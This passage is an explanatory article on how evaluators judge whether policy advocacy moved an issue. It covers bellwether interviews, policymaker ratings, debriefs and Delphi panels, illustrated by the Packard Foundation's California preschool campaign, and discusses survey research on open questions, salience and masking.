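# Bellwether interviews and expert panels for judging whether advocacy moved a policy issue

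## What advocacy evaluators try to measure, and where these techniques came from

Policy advocacy is organised work to influence what governments decide. It includes lobbying for a bill, research, coalition building, press work, public campaigns and private conversations with officials. Charities, trade associations, unions and residents' groups do this work, and private foundations pay for some of it. Advocacy evaluation assesses these efforts, including the progress they make before any policy changes. Funders and advocates want it when they have spent a year or two on an issue, no new law has passed, and they need to know whether they have made any progress.

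Evaluators have a few techniques for this that depend on questioning well-placed people. In a bellwether interview, the evaluator talks to an influential person whose job requires following many policy issues, and does not say beforehand which issue the study is about. In policymaker rating, informed people score individual politicians on their support for an issue and their influence over it. An intense-period debrief is an interview or group discussion with advocates shortly after a burst of activity. A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

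### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

People in the field had long dismissed advocacy as "too hard to measure". Harvard Family Research Project, a research group then based at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, wrote in a 2007 issue of its periodical *The Evaluation Exchange* that finding out whether a law passed is easy, but assessing what happens along the way is hard.

Two years earlier The California Endowment, one of the largest health funders in the United States, had hired the consultancy Blueprint Research & Design to find out how a foundation should evaluate its policy grants. Guthrie, Louie and colleagues (2005) noted in *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities* that foundations typically make grants for one to three years, while building a constituency, educating legislators and forging alliances can take much longer. Policy usually changes little or not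 at all within a single year, so a funder who asks annually whether the law has changed will usually get the same answer for good and bad campaigns.

Advocates can also do everything well and lose. An election may change which party controls the legislature, the economy may turn down, or opponents, whom a food bank or a literacy programme does not normally have, may outmanoeuvre them. Sometimes the aim is to stop a harmful bill, so success means that nothing happens. A group that set out to pass a bill may also find halfway through the grant that a regulator offers a better route, and the milestones it agreed with its funder then no longer fit its work.

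American lobbying rules also complicate evaluation, because they limit how far foundations can pay for lobbying on specific legislation. Nonprofits therefore ask foundations to fund other parts of the work, such as research or public education. The programme officer then has to judge one part of a campaign, even though that part's value depends on the rest. Guthrie and colleagues thought it often made more sense to evaluate the whole campaign.

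One response is to count what advocates do, but a count of activity can be nearly useless. Coffman, an evaluation consultant to the Harvard group, gave the example of email to the US Congress, which by the mid-2000s was receiving an estimated 200 million constituent messages a year, about 375,000 per member. Some offices had begun requiring senders to solve an arithmetic problem before a message would go through. The number of emails sent measured the effort of the advocates and their software, but may not have measured members' attention at all.

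Coffman's preferred response was to take interim outcomes seriously. Her example was the Million Mom March, a demonstration against weak gun laws that drew as many as 750,000 people to Washington on Mother's Day 2000. As far as she could tell, the march did not change gun policy, at least not right away. But it left behind a national network of 75 local chapters that kept pressing for gun legislation. An evaluator who looked only at changes in the law would have missed them.

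The argument is sound as far as it goes, but an evaluator who can choose among many interim outcomes after the campaign ends will nearly always find one that improved. Guthrie and colleagues therefore proposed that funder and grantee agree on benchmarks at the start. This fits awkwardly with their own observation that strategies shift, and they did not claim it was easy. The benchmarks relevant to the techniques here are changes in what decision makers pay attention to and how they talk about it. These stay relevant through most changes of tactics, since a campaign that switches from promoting a bill to lobbying a regulator still needs officials to care about the problem and see it in a particular way.

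### Agenda, salience, framing, and who caused the change

Suppose a parents' group wants the town council to narrow a fast road outside a primary school and lower its speed limit.

The *policy agenda* is the short list of issues that decision makers are giving serious attention at a given time. The council could deal with hundreds of matters but is working on only a few, say a budget deficit, a housing plan and a leaking swimming pool. *Salience* is how much attention an issue gets compared with the issues competing with it, so the school road can lose salience simply because the swimming pool closes, even if nobody thinks the road matters less. *Framing* is which aspects of an issue people stress when they describe it, and so what kind of problem they take it to be. Councillors may describe the road as a problem of reckless drivers, which calls for a police officer with a speed gun, or as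 a road so wide that it invites speeding, which calls for engineers.

An issue's salience can rise without any change in how people frame it. Suppose no councillor names a road among the town's most pressing problems in February, a car hits a pupil there in March, and by April every councillor names it. If they still describe the problem as reckless drivers, the parents have the council's attention but may be no closer to getting the road narrowed.

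Framing can also change while salience stays low. Suppose there is no crash, and the parents spend the year walking councillors along the road with a traffic engineer. In December the road still ranks below the deficit and the swimming pool, and no councillor would bring it up unasked. But those who do discuss it now talk about the width of the road instead of drivers. If the town gets a government grant for street works, they will probably spend it on a redesign. An evaluator who asked only about the town's top issues would record a success after the crash but no progress from the walks.

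Support is also separate, since a councillor may think the road urgent, agree that its design is at fault, and still vote against the scheme because of the cost. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda*, which set out the bellwether method, distinguished between where an issue stands on the agenda, how influential people are thinking and talking about it, and how likely lawmakers are to act. *Evaluating Advocacy for Developing, Adopting and Implementing Public Policy* (Cabaj, 2024), a guide for a Canadian foundation's grantees, keeps this division. It sorts the tools for studying an issue's place on the agenda into those that track awareness and interest, those that track narrative, and those that track will.

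Now suppose the council does narrow the road, after a crash, a change of mayor, a government grant and a campaign by a parents' group. *Attribution* is the claim that the group caused the change. To defend it, someone would have to know what the council would have done without the group, and there is no identical town without one to compare. Guthrie and colleagues write that policy advocacy cannot have a control group, and that even when an evaluator manages to interview all the main participants, they seldom agree on why things turned out as they did. *Contribution* is the more modest claim that the group's work was one of several causes. Evidence for it might be that the council adopted the plan the parents' engineer drew, or that councillors quoted the group's accident figures in the debate.

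Most advocacy evaluators settle for showing that a group contributed to a policy change. David Devlin-Foltz, who directed advocacy evaluation at the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation in Washington, wrote in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR) that evaluators can rarely establish precisely who made a change happen, though they can help advocates improve. *Evaluating Health-Coverage Advocacy* (2016) argues more confidently that evaluators can show whether a campaign was effective, provided they give up the methods of traditional impact evaluation. Contribution is an easy standard to meet, because almost any group that turned up to meetings contributed something. The claim is therefore useful only when the evaluator can identify the step at which the group mattered and has seriously examined rival causes.

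### Where the techniques came from

Guthrie and colleagues interviewed 20 evaluation experts, reviewed the reports then available, and found no widely used method for judging advocacy grants. More than 50 funders had recently reached the same conclusion at a meeting of Grantmakers in Health, an American association of health foundations. The methods that filled this gap came largely from particular evaluations in which the standard tools had failed.

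Harvard Family Research Project developed the bellwether interview for its evaluation of a foundation's campaign for universal preschool in California, to find out whether the issue was getting onto the state's agenda. The same group devised policymaker ratings because the usual indicators of political support (bills introduced, co-sponsors, votes) seemed inadequate and advocates already knew a great deal about where individual legislators stood. Innovation Network, a non-profit evaluation organisation, developed the intense-period debrief in 2006, when the leaders of an immigration-reform coalition it was evaluating were too busy to give interviews.

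Coffman and Reed (2009) described these techniques together in a short brief, *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*. They added system mapping, in which evaluators draw the parts of a system and the relationships they expect to change. It suits efforts to reform an organisation or a network, and has little to do with whether an issue is gaining attention. The brief became a convenient source for the whole set. Coffman had worked with Harvard Family Research Project since 1996 and Ehren Reed was on the staff of Innovation Network, so both came from the organisations that had invented the techniques. They wrote that all four methods had been tested in real evaluations, by which they meant that evaluators had used them. They described each application and what it was good for, but reported no check of the results against another measure. They said the methods were designed to be relevant to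 strategy, quick enough to inform it, and undemanding of busy advocates, but did not list accuracy as an aim.

The Delphi panel is older. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that did much of its early work for the Air Force, devised it in the 1950s to pool experts' forecasts on military questions. Evaluators borrowed it later, and Coffman and Reed did not include it among their methods.

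The table compares the four techniques. Its last column follows from whom the evaluator questions and about what.

| Technique | Who answers | When | What comes out | Salience, framing or support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellwether interview | Influential people who follow many issues, at least half with no special tie to this one | At any stage; evaluators can repeat it over several years | Interview notes: issues named without prompting, the words people use, predictions | Salience and framing directly; support in part, from respondents' own views |
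| Policymaker rating | At least three to five advocates or other informed people, who score each policymaker | At intervals, such as once a year | Numerical scores for support and influence, with the raters' confidence in them | Support |
| Intense-period debrief | Advocates who took part | Shortly after a policy window or burst of activity | An account of events, decisions and dealings behind closed doors | None directly; second-hand reports on all three, and evidence about contribution |
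| Delphi panel | Experts, anonymously | Over several rounds, on the evaluator's timetable | Group estimates, the spread of opinion, reasons | Any of them, as outside experts judge it |

Only the bellwether interview is designed to detect an issue's salience among people who have not been told which issue to discuss. The ratings and the debrief both draw on advocates, who have detailed knowledge but also a stake in the answer. A panel of experts can estimate how much attention legislators are giving an issue, but unless legislators sit on the panel, the estimate is an outsider's view.

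### How widely evaluators use them

*Advocacy and Policy Change Evaluation*, by Gardner and Brindis, is the field's main book-length treatment and draws on a survey of evaluators. In May 2014 the Aspen Institute's evaluation programme sent 23 questions to the 585 members of the American Evaluation Association's interest group on advocacy and to 1,000 other members chosen at random. It got 106 completed responses, all from people who had evaluated advocacy within the previous five years. The response rate was 7 percent overall and 9 percent in the interest group, which implies that only about half of the respondents came from that group.

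Gardner and Brindis used the answers to describe which methods evaluators did and did not use, and devoted a chapter to the purpose-built instruments that respondents mentioned often or that had appeared in the literature. This is reasonable evidence that these instruments had spread beyond their inventors. Neither the preface nor the chapter summaries give the share of evaluators who had run bellwether interviews or policymaker ratings, and because 93 percent of those approached did not answer, any such share would be a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

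Surveys of advocates suggest a narrower reach. *Speaking for Themselves*, an earlier survey by Innovation Network, found that only one organisation in four had evaluated its advocacy. For *Amplifying Nonprofit Voices*, Gardner, Williams and Hoechstetter (2023) surveyed American nonprofits again, asking which methods they used and found useful. Hoechstetter reported in *An Advocate's Takeaways on Advocacy Evaluation Practices and Needs* that after-action reviews ranked first for both use and usefulness. These are discussions held during or soon after an event, similar to the intense-period debrief. She attributed their popularity to fresh memories and how little preparation they need. Lack of time was an obstacle to evaluation for 84 percent of respondents.

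Bellwether interviews are more demanding. Coffman and Reed assign them to an external evaluator, but only 17 percent of the organisations in the 2023 survey that evaluate their advocacy used one. Most relied on staff who also had other duties. An advocate who calls a legislator's chief of staff to ask, in general terms, what is on this year's agenda will have trouble concealing which issue prompted the call. Bellwether interviews, the technique best suited to measuring salience, are therefore likely to remain limited to evaluations that a foundation pays an outsider to carry out.

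## Bellwether interviews, and their first use on preschool in California

Elizabeth Blair, who set out the interview method for Harvard Family Research Project in 2007, described bellwethers as thought leaders whose opinions carry "substantial weight and predictive value". If their opinions carry weight, getting them to think about an issue is itself progress. If their opinions are also predictive, an evaluator can learn from 40 of them what the rest of the state capital will be working on next year. An evaluator who tells a funder that a law is coming relies on that predictive value, and the method's first use, in California, gives reason to be careful about such forecasts.

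Much of Coffman and Reed's five-step procedure would suit any interview study. It differs from ordinary practice in whom evaluators choose to interview and what they tell those people beforehand.

### Choosing the people

Evaluators first choose categories of people whose opinions matter for the issue. Coffman and Reed suggest policymakers, journalists, funders, researchers, business leaders, trade associations and advocates. In California the Harvard group used six: policymakers from the legislature and the executive, advocates, academics and think tanks, the media, business representatives, and funders. The choice matters because evaluators will not hear objections from a group they leave out.

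Next they set criteria for individuals, such as political party, region, sex and ethnic background, and ask experts on the subject to nominate people who fit. At least half of those chosen should have no special connection to the issue. For the road outside the primary school, the councillor who chairs the transport committee has a connection, and so does anyone with a child at the school. The editor of the local newspaper and the head of the chamber of commerce probably do not. Coffman and Reed reason that when unconnected people know about an issue, advocacy is a more likely explanation than personal experience. That is fair, but the editor may also know about the road because a car hit a pupil there, or because a rival group has been campaigning for a speed camera. The rule therefore helps more with measuring the issue's salience accurately than with identifying who made it salient.

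The rule also lets evaluators compare the two halves of the sample. If mentions of the road rise only among people who already dealt with roads, the parents have energised their existing audience but not yet reached a new one.

Asking experts to nominate bellwethers works against all this, because people who know a lot about preschool mostly know other people who care about preschool. Joelle Cook of Organizational Research Services, an evaluation firm in Seattle, described a similar difficulty on the American Evaluation Association's blog. Her firm worked closely with its clients to list bellwethers, then had to settle in part for whoever was available, since bellwethers are busy and officials leave office. Leaders whom an advocate can name and who agree to an interview are probably friendlier to the advocate's issue than leaders in general.

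### From open questions to specific ones

Evaluators give only the general subject in the invitation, because a legislator who saw the word "preschool" might ask an aide for a briefing or pass the request to whichever colleague handles education. In either case the evaluator would be measuring the preparation. The invitation can still be honest. Cook's firm truthfully told people that the interview would cover a range of policy issues.

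The interview then moves from general questions to specific ones. Coffman and Reed published six sample questions, which the table paraphrases in order, along with what each can measure.

| Question | What the answers measure |
|---|---|
| Which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda? | Salience, through unprompted mentions |
| How familiar are you with this policy? | Awareness after a prompt; framing, if the interviewer asks what the person knows |
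| Who are its main advocates and opponents? | How visible each side is |
| Given present conditions, should the state adopt it now or soon? | The respondent's own support; framing, through the reasons given |
| How likely is adoption within five years? | A forecast |
| If the state adopts it, what should worry the state about carrying it out? | Framing, through the problems people think of |

Only the opening question measures salience as the method intends. Once the interviewer has mentioned preschool, a polite and well-informed person will have something to say about it, and the length of the reply shows little about whether the subject was already on their mind.

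None of the six questions is directly about framing. Evaluators have to infer it from the words people choose, so the interviewer needs a recording or nearly verbatim notes. If the notes say only "supports preschool", they leave out the person's reasons. One supporter may have said that preschool is the cheapest way to raise test scores, and another that working parents need somewhere safe to leave a child, and the two would probably back different bills.

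The question about immediate adoption of the policy mixes what a person wants with what they think the state can manage. A legislator who loves the idea but knows the budget is in deficit might answer no, and an evaluator would count her as unconvinced. Asking about each separately would fix this. The forecast question is also ambiguous, because "fairly likely" can mean a 40 percent chance to one person and an 80 percent chance to another. Asking for a percentage would let evaluators score the answers five years later. Even so, 40 people's forecasts about whether one law will pass test their collective judgement only once.

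### Turning answers into findings

Coding means sorting what people said into categories that evaluators can count and compare. For the opening question, the evaluator records whether each person named the issue, in what position, and alongside what else. This requires a rule for whether answers such as "education", "early childhood" or "child care costs" count as mentions of preschool. The choice of rule matters less than fixing it before anyone reads the answers and applying it the same way each time. Ideally, two people code every interview separately, without knowing which year it comes from, and then compare results. Neither Blair nor Coffman and Reed discuss this, although small differences in coding can change a result from 40 interviews, as the worked example below shows.

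In answers to the later questions, evaluators look for the advocates' messages repeated by people who have no tie to the campaign. This is some of the best evidence the method can produce, provided the message is distinctive. A leader who quotes the campaign's estimate of the return on a dollar of preschool spending probably got it from the campaign, directly or through a newspaper, whereas a general statement such as "children are our future" could have come from anywhere.

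Coffman and Reed say evaluators can use the results to tell the funder how much progress the advocates have made, and to tell the advocates what gaps leaders have in their knowledge and how they are responding to the advocates' messages. In California, the Harvard group asked extra questions about messages and promotional activities, looked at which had made the most lasting impression on bellwethers, and discussed possible changes of strategy with the people running the programme.

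### The Packard Foundation's preschool programme

In 2003 the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large Californian funder, began a ten-year grant programme to make voluntary, good-quality preschool available to every three- and four-year-old in the state by 2013. It had awarded $45 million in grants for this by 2009, according to *On the Cusp in California* (Jacobson, 2009), a report for the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank.

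The Harvard Family Research Project interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005, none of whom represented organisations that Packard funded. They came from the governor's office, the administration, both houses of the legislature, business, the media, universities and think tanks, advocacy and philanthropy. The interviewers asked how familiar they were with efforts to promote universal preschool, whether they saw it as a priority on the state's agenda, and how likely they thought California was to establish it soon. In 2008 the project repeated the interviews with more than 70 people, after adding 30 local leaders.

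In *Preschool for California's Children*, Coffman, Weiss and colleagues (2009) summarised the first five years of the evaluation. They concluded that the programme had made considerable progress, that a strong community of advocates had formed "to firmly root preschool on the state's policy agenda", and that support among state and local policymakers was no longer only nominal. They also suggested changes to the grantmaking that would improve the chances of the children who needed preschool most.

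It is hard to say how much of this came from the bellwethers. Harvard Family Research Project also used media tracking, policy tracking, ratings of policymakers, and reports from grantees in the evaluation. The accounts that introduced the bellwether method to other evaluators don't include an example of the figure it is meant to produce. Blair explained how the interviews worked but not how many people had named preschool in 2005. Coffman and Reed gave the size of both waves but no percentages for either. The abstract of the midpoint summary also gives no figures for its conclusions. The Packard Foundation's own account of the decade drew on evaluation findings for 2003 to 2008 and for 2008 to 2013, but it is a graphic for general readers and can't replace a table of answers by year.

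Three features of the design would limit what such a number could show.

Concealment was only partial, because the interviewees knew that the conversation would be about education policy for children in California. The interviewer first asked for the top three issues on the whole state agenda, stressing that this meant "not just issues related to children", and then narrowed to children's issues. This was a sensible precaution, but a person who has agreed to talk about children's education will more readily think of preschool than one who expects to talk about politics in general. Survey researchers can test by experiment how much such a cue shifts open answers. In California it probably inflated the number of unprompted mentions in both waves. If the cue had the same effect each time, it would distort the change between waves less than the level in either one.

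The 2005 interviews also came two years after the grants began, so they are not a baseline. A task force set up by the state's superintendent of schools had proposed universal preschool in 1998, and the state's Master Plan for Education did so again in 2002. Some of the bellwethers who knew about preschool in 2005 would therefore have known about it even if Packard had never made a grant.

Finally, the sample changed because the second wave added local leaders. Suppose that 8 of 40 state-level leaders name preschool in both years, and that 12 of the 30 new local leaders name it too. School superintendents and mayors might well be closer to the subject than a state budget aide. The share naming preschool would then rise from 20 percent in the first wave to 29 percent in the second without anyone changing their mind. Reporting the state-level leaders separately would fix this, and the Harvard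 group could have done so, since the local leaders were an addition. Coffman and Reed don't say whether the state-level leaders in 2008 were the same people as in 2005, which also matters.

Parker's *Evaluation of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's Preschool for California's Children* tells the story from inside the foundation. It is a teaching case, a true story that foundation staff work through as if they had to make the decisions themselves. By her account, the nine-year evaluation changed course several times, because methods were not working or the foundation's strategy had shifted. One difficulty she lists is getting information that does more than verify what programme officers already know. This is a serious problem for interviews with insiders, because programme officers at a large state foundation talk to many of the same people and may already have heard from them that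 preschool is on the agenda. The interviews are more useful when they reach people outside that circle, which is another reason to follow the rule about unconnected bellwethers.

### Proposition 82, and what leaders can predict

In June 2006, between the two waves, Californians voted on the policy the programme was promoting. Proposition 82 was a ballot initiative, a law that citizens propose and voters decide. Its chief proponent was Rob Reiner, an actor and film director who had won a 1998 initiative for children's programmes. The measure would have added a 1.7 percent income tax on individuals earning at least $400,000 and couples earning more than $800,000. The tax would have raised at least $23 billion over ten years, and about 70 percent of the state's four-year-olds would have enrolled in free half-day preschool. PACE, a Californian education research centre, estimated that about 64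 percent already attended some kind of preschool.

Jacobson's 2009 report lists many leaders and organisations that supported the measure, including advocacy groups, education organisations, legislators, law enforcement officials, professors and local chambers of commerce. The two main Democratic candidates for governor also favoured it, but the sitting governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, opposed it because it would raise taxes. The public also seemed to support it at first. In March 2006 the Los Angeles Times article *Voters Widely Back Measure on Preschools* reported a Public Policy Institute of California survey in which 66 percent were in favour. Support then fell to 52 percent in an April poll and about 41 percent just before the vote, according to Linda Jacobson's 2006 *Education Week* article, *Defeat of Calif. Preschool Initiative Is Major Disappointment for Advocates*. More than 60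 percent of voters rejected the measure.

Opponents had argued that it would create a new bureaucracy, that parents might end up paying, and that most of the benefit would go to families who could already afford preschool. In March, Reiner had resigned from the state commission he chaired, amid a scandal over advertisements promoting preschool that it ran shortly before the campaign. Voters rejected a $600 million bond for public libraries on the same day, though by a much narrower margin, 53 to 47, so some of them may have opposed any new spending.

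A poll of leaders in 2005 could not have predicted this result. Even voters' stated intentions three months before the vote differed from it by more than 25 points. Bellwether interviews measure how much attention an issue gets from the people who decide what a legislature takes up. When a measure goes to the ballot, those people have one vote each, and opponents may use their enthusiasm as an argument against it. Bruce Fuller, a Berkeley education professor who opposed the California measure, said after the vote that a "small elite circle" had led the campaign.

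The interviews might have done better at finding the objections. Jacobson's 2009 report describes existing child-care providers who used the fees for older children to subsidise the more expensive care of babies and feared that free preschool would take those older children away. They also objected to a requirement that teachers hold a bachelor's degree. A question about what would worry people in carrying out the policy is well suited to drawing out such objections. But Harvard's six categories did not include providers, except any who happened to be among the advocates.

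Leaders' attention was a better guide to what officials would do next. Preschool stayed on the agenda after the defeat. A month before the vote, Schwarzenegger had proposed $50 million to expand the state's existing programme for poor children, and his administration went on to back a new prekindergarten and literacy programme. Spending on the State Preschool Program grew by more than $128 million between the 2003–04 and 2007–08 budget years, and in 2008 the legislature merged five separate programmes into one. The Harvard evaluators gave some of the credit to the foundation's grantees, writing that without them the money "could have been an easy target for spending cuts". That may be right, but interviews about the state's priorities cannot show whether the grantees protected the money.

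California did not legislate for universal preschool, open to all four-year-olds, until 2021, fifteen years after the ballot. The forecast question covered the next five years, which ended in 2010 for people interviewed in 2005 and in 2013 for those interviewed in 2008. The state had no universal programme at either date. In 2009 Jacobson thought one unlikely in the near future, since the state faced a shortfall of more than a quarter of its budget. The Packard Foundation (2014) announced at the end of its ten years that preschool was available to all four-year-olds who needed it most, which fell short of the original goal of reaching every three- and four-year-old.

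Anyone who said "likely within five years" was therefore wrong about the date, though "eventually" was correct. Bellwether interviews seem to show which ideas are respectable and which objections are circulating, but an evaluator can't learn from either when a budget will collapse or who will win a referendum. One policy in one state is thin evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason not to treat a high score from bellwethers as a forecast that a law will pass.

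### Two later uses

Cook and her colleague Steve Mumford used the method on two other projects and presented the work at the American Evaluation Association's 2011 conference. One project evaluated a communication campaign to promote library funding, with measurements before and after. The campaign addressed the public and, through the public, local decision makers, so a change among bellwethers would have been an indirect effect. In the other project, Organizational Research Services interviewed bellwethers about education reform to help advocates plan their messages and judge how much progress was realistic.

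Cook describes the designs and gives some practical advice but reports no findings from either project. She suggests that interviews held afterward can help show what a campaign contributed to changes in political will. A before-and-after design is weak evidence of that contribution, since library funding might have risen up the agenda because the county had just closed three branches.

Using bellwether interviews to plan a campaign is easier to defend. If five influential people independently object to a policy's cost, the advocate should prepare an answer, whether or not most leaders share the objection.

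### How much a rise in mentions can show

Evaluators can use percentages to report a change. Suppose they interview 40 bellwethers and 6 (15 percent) name the issue unprompted. Two years later they interview another 40, and 14 (35 percent) name it, a rise of 20 percentage points.

Some of that rise could be luck in who happened to be interviewed. The standard way to allow for luck treats each wave as a random draw from a large population of leaders. For each wave, multiply the share who named the issue by the share who did not, and divide by the number of interviews. Add the two results and take the square root:

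√(0.15 × 0.85 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.094

This is the standard error, about 9.4 percentage points. A simple 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 18 points, either side of the estimate. It runs from roughly 2 to 38 points, so the true rise could be very small or very large. If 13 people had named the issue in the second wave instead of 14, the interval would have included zero, so one coder's decision about whether "education" counts as preschool could determine whether the rise is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test suits small counts better than the simple formula. It gives a probability of about 7 percent that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if nothing had changed, which most researchers would not call conclusive.

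Even this overstates the certainty, because the evaluators picked the 40 by hand and the formula accounts only for the luck of a random draw. The formula leaves out errors from nominators who suggested people they knew and from leaders who declined, and a larger sample would not reduce those errors.

Hand-picked people also resemble each other. Several may work in the same building, read the same newsletter and have heard the same speech. If that overlap means that 40 interviews give only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval widens to about minus 6 to plus 46.

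In some states, though, perhaps a hundred or so people would qualify as bellwethers, so 40 interviews would cover a large share of them and luck in the draw would matter less than the formula assumes. If evaluators choose people in the same biased way in both waves, much of the bias may also cancel out of the change. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is enough to work out how much to adjust the interval. An evaluator would do better to publish the counts, say how the names were chosen, and describe the result as a rise from 6 to 14 among the people interviewed, not as a measure of leaders in general.

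Re-interviewing the same 40 people makes each person their own comparison, so differences between leaders no longer add noise. The evidence now depends on how many people switched in each direction. Suppose the 6 who named the issue at the start all name it again, and 8 others join them. The interval for the rise narrows to about 8 to 32 points. Now suppose all 6 drop the issue and 14 different people pick it up. The totals are the same, so two separate samples could not distinguish this case from the first, but the interval runs from about minus 1 to 41 points, and the issue seems to drift in and out of people's minds.

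If evaluators interview the same people again, the topic is no longer secret. Someone who spent half an hour on preschool two years ago may remember it when the same organisation calls, and may mention preschool out of courtesy or because the earlier interview set them thinking. California at that time also limited legislators to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate, so some of those interviewed in 2005 had to be out of their seats by 2008. The evaluator then has to either keep interviewing former politicians or replace them and go back to comparing different people.

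A compromise is to re-interview half of the original group and recruit new people by the same criteria for the other half. If the returning people name the issue much more often than the new ones, the earlier interview probably prompted them, and the evaluator should use only the new people's answers to estimate how much attention the issue is getting. With 20 people in each half, only a very large gap could be distinguished from chance.

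## Experiments on unprompted questions, masked topics and placebo items

Evaluators who use bellwether interviews assume that an issue a leader names without prompting is salient, and that leaders answer more candidly when they have not been told the topic. Nobody appears to have tested either assumption on bellwethers, but survey researchers have tested the first on the general public. The evidence on masking (withholding the specific issue or sponsor of a study) comes from mock crime interviews and evaluations of aid projects. Only one of the studies below questioned legislators and lobbyists, and it tested how much credit insiders give an organisation that did nothing.

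### What people name when nobody prompts them

An open question lets people answer in their own words, and a closed question gives them a list. Researchers compare the two with a split sample, asking each version of a randomly chosen half of the respondents. In a well-known experiment published in *Science* in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They asked the other group the same question but offered four problems that people rarely volunteer (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legal abortion and pollution), along with the option to name a different one. About 2 percent of the first group named any of the four, compared with about 60 percent of the second.

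This favours the bellwether method's open question. If an evaluator showed leaders a list that included preschool, their answers would mainly reflect people's tendency to choose from lists. But Schuman and Scott also found a weakness in open questions. When they asked about the most important events or changes of the past half century, hardly anyone volunteered the invention of the computer, yet about three in ten chose it from a list. People probably took the open question to be about wars and assassinations. A legislator asked for the top issues on the policy agenda may likewise think only of bills and leave out a matter that a regulator is about to settle.

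In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), the American political scientist John Geer tested by experiment whether answers to open questions reflect people's real concerns, and found that on balance they do. Critics had also suspected that open questions favour articulate people. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988), Geer found that almost everyone answered such questions, and that the few who did not seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to reply.

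How articulate people are should matter even less among bellwethers, who discuss policy for a living. But bellwethers have motives that ordinary respondents lack, and a committee chair, for example, may name her own bill because she wants people to think it is important.

### Importance and badness

Pollsters have asked Americans about the "most important problem" facing the country since the 1930s, and political scientists have long treated the answers as a measure of salience. In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003), a working paper he published as a journal article in 2005, Christopher Wlezien argued that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how bad things are. He defines an issue's "importance" as the weight a person gives it when judging politicians, and its "problem status" as the distance between what the person wants and what the person is getting. In his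 model, multiplying the two shows how pressing the issue is, and people name the issue with the highest product.

Suppose a councillor gives the town's budget a weight of 0.5, the road outside the school 0.3 and the swimming pool 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 10, the budget is 2 points from where she wants it, the road 6 and the pool 3. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives 1.0, 1.8 and 0.6, so she names the road, although she cares more about the budget. Then tax receipts fall and the budget gap grows to 5, which raises its product to 2.5. She now names the budget, though her view of the road has not changed.

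If the council fixes the road, an interviewee stops mentioning it, however much she still cares about children's safety. A drop in mentions may therefore mean that advocates won.

To see how far this happens in practice, Wlezien used Gallup polls, mainly from 1973 to 2000. He measured the economy with an index of leading indicators, and the threat to national security by how many more Americans disliked Russia than liked it. When the economy weakened, more people named economic problems and fewer named defence or other problems. The decrease almost exactly offset the increase, and the total number of problems people named did not change.

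Together, these two measures accounted for just over 73 percent of the variation in economic mentions, a little under 60 percent in foreign affairs mentions, and about 68 percent in mentions of all other problems, even though neither measure contains any information about schools or crime. These percentages may be too high, because Wlezien had at most 28 yearly observations and two series that drift slowly can match by coincidence. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because people have limited attention.

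Wlezien treated the remaining variation as the most that changes in importance could explain, and tested whether it reflected importance. If it did, politicians should follow public opinion on defence spending more closely in years when the adjusted mentions of defence were high. He found weak evidence of this, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and no evidence that the public responded more to spending decisions in those years.

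Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers about the most important "problem" and the most important "issue" were very similar. Both mostly reflected how bad people thought things were, so changing the wording does not remove this influence.

Coffman and Reed's bellwether question asks which issues are at the top of the policy agenda, so a leader is supposed to report what decision makers are working on, not what she personally worries about. Ordinary voters sometimes answer this way without being asked to. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found that people in 2005 often named the issues prominent in that year's campaign, even when they had no particular knowledge of them. This is a flaw in a poll meant to find out what voters care about, but it is what an evaluator wants from a bellwether.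 The answers still don't show that an advocate moved an issue, because decision makers also turn to problems that have got worse, so the agenda they report changes with events.

Saying that an issue is important may not predict what a person does about it either. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels used American surveys from 1979 and 1980 and found that the issues voters rated as more important did not count for more in how they judged candidates or voted. Legislators may be more consistent, since they have to decide where to spend their time, but this would need checking against what they do.

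### A limit of three answers

The bellwether question asks for three issues, so mentions of one issue depend even more directly on mentions of the others. Forty leaders can give at most 120 answers. A leader who names a new crisis has to leave out another issue, unless they would otherwise have named fewer than three.

Suppose 40 leaders each name their top three issues, and 14 name preschool, 6 of them in first or second place and 8 in third. Two years later the state runs out of money, and all 40 put the budget first, though none had named it before. Their earlier first and second issues move down a place, and their third drops off the list. Preschool falls from 14 mentions (35 percent) to 6 (15 percent), although no leader has changed their mind about it.

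Conversely, if the first interviews take place during the budget crisis and the second after it, preschool rises from 6 mentions to 14 for reasons unrelated to the advocates. This is the same rise that the previous section tested for statistical significance. A larger sample would not help, because the rise is real and the evaluator's mistake is about its cause.

Evaluators can reduce this problem with fairly little effort. After the leader names three issues, the interviewer can ask "What else?" until the leader has no more to name, and record the order. In the example, the 8 leaders who dropped preschool from third place would then name it fourth, and the evaluator could see that it had lost one place to the budget. If evaluators also published the counts for every issue, not only the funder's, readers could see what had displaced it.

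Question order matters because an earlier question brings related things to mind. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviewed the evidence that the wording, form and placement of survey questions affect the answers. The Harvard group guarded against order effects in California by asking general questions before specific ones. But telling people in advance that the interview would be about children's education was in effect an earlier question, and no question order could undo it.

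One answer can also prompt the next. A leader who names teachers' pay first is already thinking about education, and may mention preschool sooner than if she had started with prisons. This affects individual interviews more than totals, unless an event such as a teachers' strike gives many leaders the same starting point.

### Hiding the topic from respondents

James Copestake and colleagues at the University of Bath developed the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP), the best-documented way of masking a study's purpose in evaluation interviews. Development charities, companies and others use it to find out whether a project changed the lives of the people it was meant to help. If a charity that gave out seeds asks farmers whether the seeds helped, many will say yes out of politeness or in the hope of more seeds. QuIP interviewers instead ask what has changed in people's lives over a certain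 period, and why.

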